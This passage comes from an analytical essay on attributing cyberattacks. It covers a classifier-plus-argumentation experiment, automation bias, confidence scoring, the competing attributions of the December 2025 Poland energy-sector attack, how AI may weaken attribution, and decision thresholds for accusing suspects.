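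The researchers trained a classifier on the first 90% of attacks against each team and tested it on the rest. The classifier used counts of the bytes and processor instructions in each exploit, and it picked the right attacker out of 19 teams in 37% of cases. Most of its errors involved exploits that several teams had used against the same target. The researchers call this shared use deception, and it accounted for just under 35% of distinct attacks.

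They then added a program that builds arguments for and against each suspect. It starts from facts, such as which team last used an exploit, and applies strict rules without exception and defeasible rules unless something contradicts them. For example, one defeasible rule makes a team a suspect because it reused another team's exploit, and another counts against that team because the delay before reuse doesn't fit its past behaviour. An argument survives if every counterargument fails. If two arguments conflict and neither is stronger, the program accepts neither.

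The classifier then chooses from the remaining suspects. The researchers extended their first set of rules twice.

| System | Average number of suspects | Attacker among the suspects | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 19 | 100% | 37% |
| First set of rules | About 6 | 66% | 50% |
| With rules for new exploits | 5 | 68% | 53% |
| With revised timing rules | About 7.5 | 78% | 62% |

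The last version did best although it kept more suspects than the other two. The original timing rule often excluded every team when one began using someone else's exploit. Even in the last version, the rules excluded the real attacker in 22% of cases before the classifier made its choice, which accounted for more than half of the remaining errors. Investigators should therefore be able to restore an excluded suspect to the shortlist.

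The experiment tested copying, not planting evidence to frame someone. Teams could score points with a copied exploit whether or not anyone blamed its inventor. Under one strict rule, when several teams have used an exploit, the first to use it is not the culprit. In a real investigation, that rule would clear any group whose tools had leaked. The method helps investigators mainly by letting them see which rule excluded a suspect, remove it and run the program again.

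### Automation bias and political evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to check an automated result too little. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flight task, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. The task was very different from attribution, but an analyst who approves an AI system's draft could make the same two kinds of error.

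An analyst who sees the AI system's answer before judging a case may add little evidence by agreeing with it. Suppose such an analyst approves 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of only 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. Suppose instead that the analyst works without seeing the answer, and names attacker A in 60% of A's attacks and 6% of other attacks. If the analyst's errors are independent of the system's, naming A has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 6, or 10. Analysts should therefore record their own judgement before they see the system's answer. Managers can also add old cases with known answers and planted clues to the analysts' workload, to measure how often they approve a mistake.

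Specialists in politics can contribute evidence that isn't in the malware or the logs. *Cyber Attribution* (2020), based on interviews with experts in Britain about identifying false flags, identifies four ways to bring in non-technical evidence: interdisciplinary teams, teaching technical staff about political context, information-sharing platforms, and outsourcing. Interviews can show what practitioners recommend, but not how many false flags each method would expose.

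If specialists confer too early, their findings can become less independent. A malware analyst who knows that Russia had a motive may read ambiguous code as Russian. If the team then counts both the code and the motive as evidence, it counts the motive twice. Specialists can avoid this by writing down their findings before the team meets.

### How frameworks weight evidence and word confidence

Trend Micro gives common types of evidence preset scores. Each score combines a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source with a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information, where A and 1 are the best. A single internet address gets D4, and a custom malware loader gets A2. A nickname that recurs on several forums and consistent targeting of one industry both get B2. Analysts can't change these scores during a case, so they can't raise the score of a clue that supports their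 theory.

Fixed scores also prevent analysts from correcting a score that doesn't fit the case. A stolen custom tool would still get A2, even though the theft makes it misleading. The scores also combine how reliable an observation is with how strongly it indicates who was responsible. An address in a company's own logs may be a completely reliable observation but weak evidence of who was responsible, yet its grade, D, is for a source that is "not usually reliable".

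Trend Micro then sorts the evidence under the four headings of the Diamond Model, a common way of describing an intrusion: adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. Confidence grows when evidence under several headings points to the same attacker. But one deception can affect more than one heading, as when Turla used Iranian tools (capability) and servers (infrastructure). The company also requires analysts to build the strongest alternative explanation, and does not raise its confidence until evidence rules that explanation out. This is a better safeguard than counting how many headings agree, provided the alternatives include a frame-up.

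Companies word their conclusions differently. In the Polish case, ESET states "medium confidence" and lists reasons for and against its conclusion, while Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* states "moderate confidence". Neither phrase specifies a probability, but Britain's NCSC gave one of 95% or more for the Olympic attack.

A probability alone doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. Two analysts may both arrive at 70%, one from many independent records and the other from a single log. The US intelligence agencies' 2015 analytic standards, which Trend Micro cites as an influence on its framework, treat likelihood and confidence separately. They define "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. For the invented case above, an investigator could write that A is very likely responsible, at about 92%, but with only moderate confidence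 because the figure falls to 54% without one server record.

### The attack on Poland's energy system

The evidence behind ESET's and CERT Polska's competing attributions can be set out in the same way.

| Evidence | Points to | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked servers and routers used like those of Static Tundra | Static Tundra (FSB) | Another group had access to the same devices |
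| A wiper that works like one from Ukraine | Sandworm (GRU) | Its author copied the approach or arrived at it independently |
| Spreading the wiper through a Windows feature | Sandworm | Another group used a publicly described method |
| An attempt to destroy data at an energy company | Sandworm | Static Tundra had new orders |
| A second wiper, largely written by a language model | Nobody | None needed |

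ESET compared the main wiper, DynoWiper, with ZOV, which it attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Both skip certain folders and treat small and large files differently. The scripts that spread them do similar things, but their code isn't strongly similar. ESET also knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. As evidence against Sandworm's involvement, it noted that Sandworm had usually hidden its attacks in Poland or disguised them as ransomware.

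Dragos blamed Electrum, its name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm. The company drew on its own incident response work, so it may have had evidence that ESET lacked. But both companies compared the attack with the same group's history, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

ESET's suggestion that another group prepared the attack for Sandworm has a precedent. In 2025, ESET confirmed that a group called UAC-0099 had broken into targets in Ukraine and handed them over to Sandworm. In Poland, however, the attackers used the infrastructure that CERT Polska matched to Static Tundra to break in, steal data, deploy the wiper and damage server disks. They used one hijacked server both to log in to several victims' networks and to run DynoWiper directly. If Sandworm took over after the break-in, it must have kept using infrastructure like Static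 Tundra's.

Motive is hard to use as evidence here. GDN Online quoted Google's John Hultquist as saying that the FSB-linked group had always had the means for such an attack, but the question was whether it had the motivation. The attribution, if correct, suggests that it did. That inference is reasonable, but investigators can't then use the inferred motive as further evidence for the attribution.

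The later British and EU accusations against the FSB strengthen the case only if they reflect intelligence separate from CERT Polska's analysis. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, still gave both attributions after an update on 31 July. Dragos contributed to the entry, so an AI system shouldn't count the Sandworm attribution there as independent support for Dragos's conclusion.

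In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but the heat supply continued. After more than three months, investigators found that the attackers had come in through a private mobile network, and identified the device they had worked from. Comparing the traffic to that device with the infrastructure used in the other attacks could test the FSB attribution fairly independently.

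Records of who controlled the hijacked servers and routers in December would help most. If the same operators were using them for Static Tundra's espionage on the same days, the case against Static Tundra would be much stronger. Evidence that several groups shared the devices would weaken it. Investigators could also look for privately held malware samples that share DynoWiper's unusual code. The wiper contains a file path from the computer it was built on, but CERT Polska found no other public samples with that path. Orders or messages from inside either service could show who planned the attack and whether the two worked together.

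The public evidence supports Static Tundra's involvement better than Sandworm's, mainly because the infrastructure connects several stages of the attack, while the similarities in the malware are general. It is less clear who wrote the wiper. A conclusion should give a separate probability for each question. For illustration, suppose an investigator gives Static Tundra alone 60%, Sandworm alone 15%, both together 20% and anyone else 5%. Static Tundra's involvement is then 80% likely, Sandworm's 35% and Russia's at least 95%.

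### Whether AI will make attribution unreliable

The Polish case also supports the argument that AI will make attribution less reliable. CERT Polska concluded that the second wiper had no distinctive features and could not help identify the attacker. If more groups generate malware with AI, investigators will lose one of their main ways of connecting attacks. AI also makes false clues easier to produce.

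But attackers leave evidence outside their code. Lee describes how, in August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the domains behind a scanning platform and a relay for disguising traffic. From May 2018 until June 2026, a contractor group had worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. An AI agent that can rewrite malware in minutes can't erase a company's past dealings with its clients. Even so, knowing who the clients were isn't enough to establish which of them ordered a particular attack.

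Governments can also gather evidence from inside rivals' networks, which Lohn notes they have the authority and capacity to penetrate, and from human sources who may know who gave an order. Criminals still have to collect and spend their money, which investigators may be able to trace, and model providers may have records of an attack. A motive that few actors share can also help identify the attacker, although an attacker who wants to frame someone will choose a victim that the framed party has reason to attack.

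AI will probably weaken attributions most when they rely on code, wording and common techniques, which are also the clues that small security companies and outside researchers can most easily check. Governments and large providers may still be able to identify attackers, but more of their evidence will be private. The public would then have to take more attributions on trust, even if they were no less accurate.

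### When waiting is better than naming

Whether to name a suspect depends on the consequences as well as the probability that the suspect is responsible. Suppose a correct accusation does 1 unit of good and a false one does 4 units of harm. Naming the suspect is then better than staying silent only if the probability is above 4 ÷ (1 + 4), or 80%. For a private warning to likely victims, a mistake might do only 0.5 units of harm, and the threshold would be 33%.

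Waiting for more evidence can be better even when the probability that the suspect is responsible is above the threshold. Suppose investigators are 85% sure and can run another test that takes three months. The test is positive in 90% of cases when the suspect is responsible and in 10% when someone else is. The delay reduces the value of a correct accusation or warning by a quarter. A positive result would raise the probability to 98%, while a negative one would lower it to 39%, and the investigators would stay silent.

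| Action | Expected value now | Expected value after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Private warning | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The investigators should warn potential victims at once but delay the public accusation. The accusation is worth delaying unless waiting would reduce its value by about 60% or more.

This calculation assumes that attackers don't respond to the defender's policy. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky model several potential attackers and a defender who wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, which gives them more reason to attack too. An AI system that blames Sandworm for every wiper attack could encourage other groups to launch them for the same reason.

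Their model also shows that seeking too much certainty can weaken deterrence. A defender who would have acted on fairly good evidence may hold back when a further test is ambiguous, and attackers can take this into account. Deterrence improves if the defender can commit in advance to a response for each kind of evidence, although the best commitment doesn't always mean retaliating more. Before an attack, a government could therefore set its thresholds for private warnings, public accusations and sanctions, and decide how long it will wait at most for further tests.
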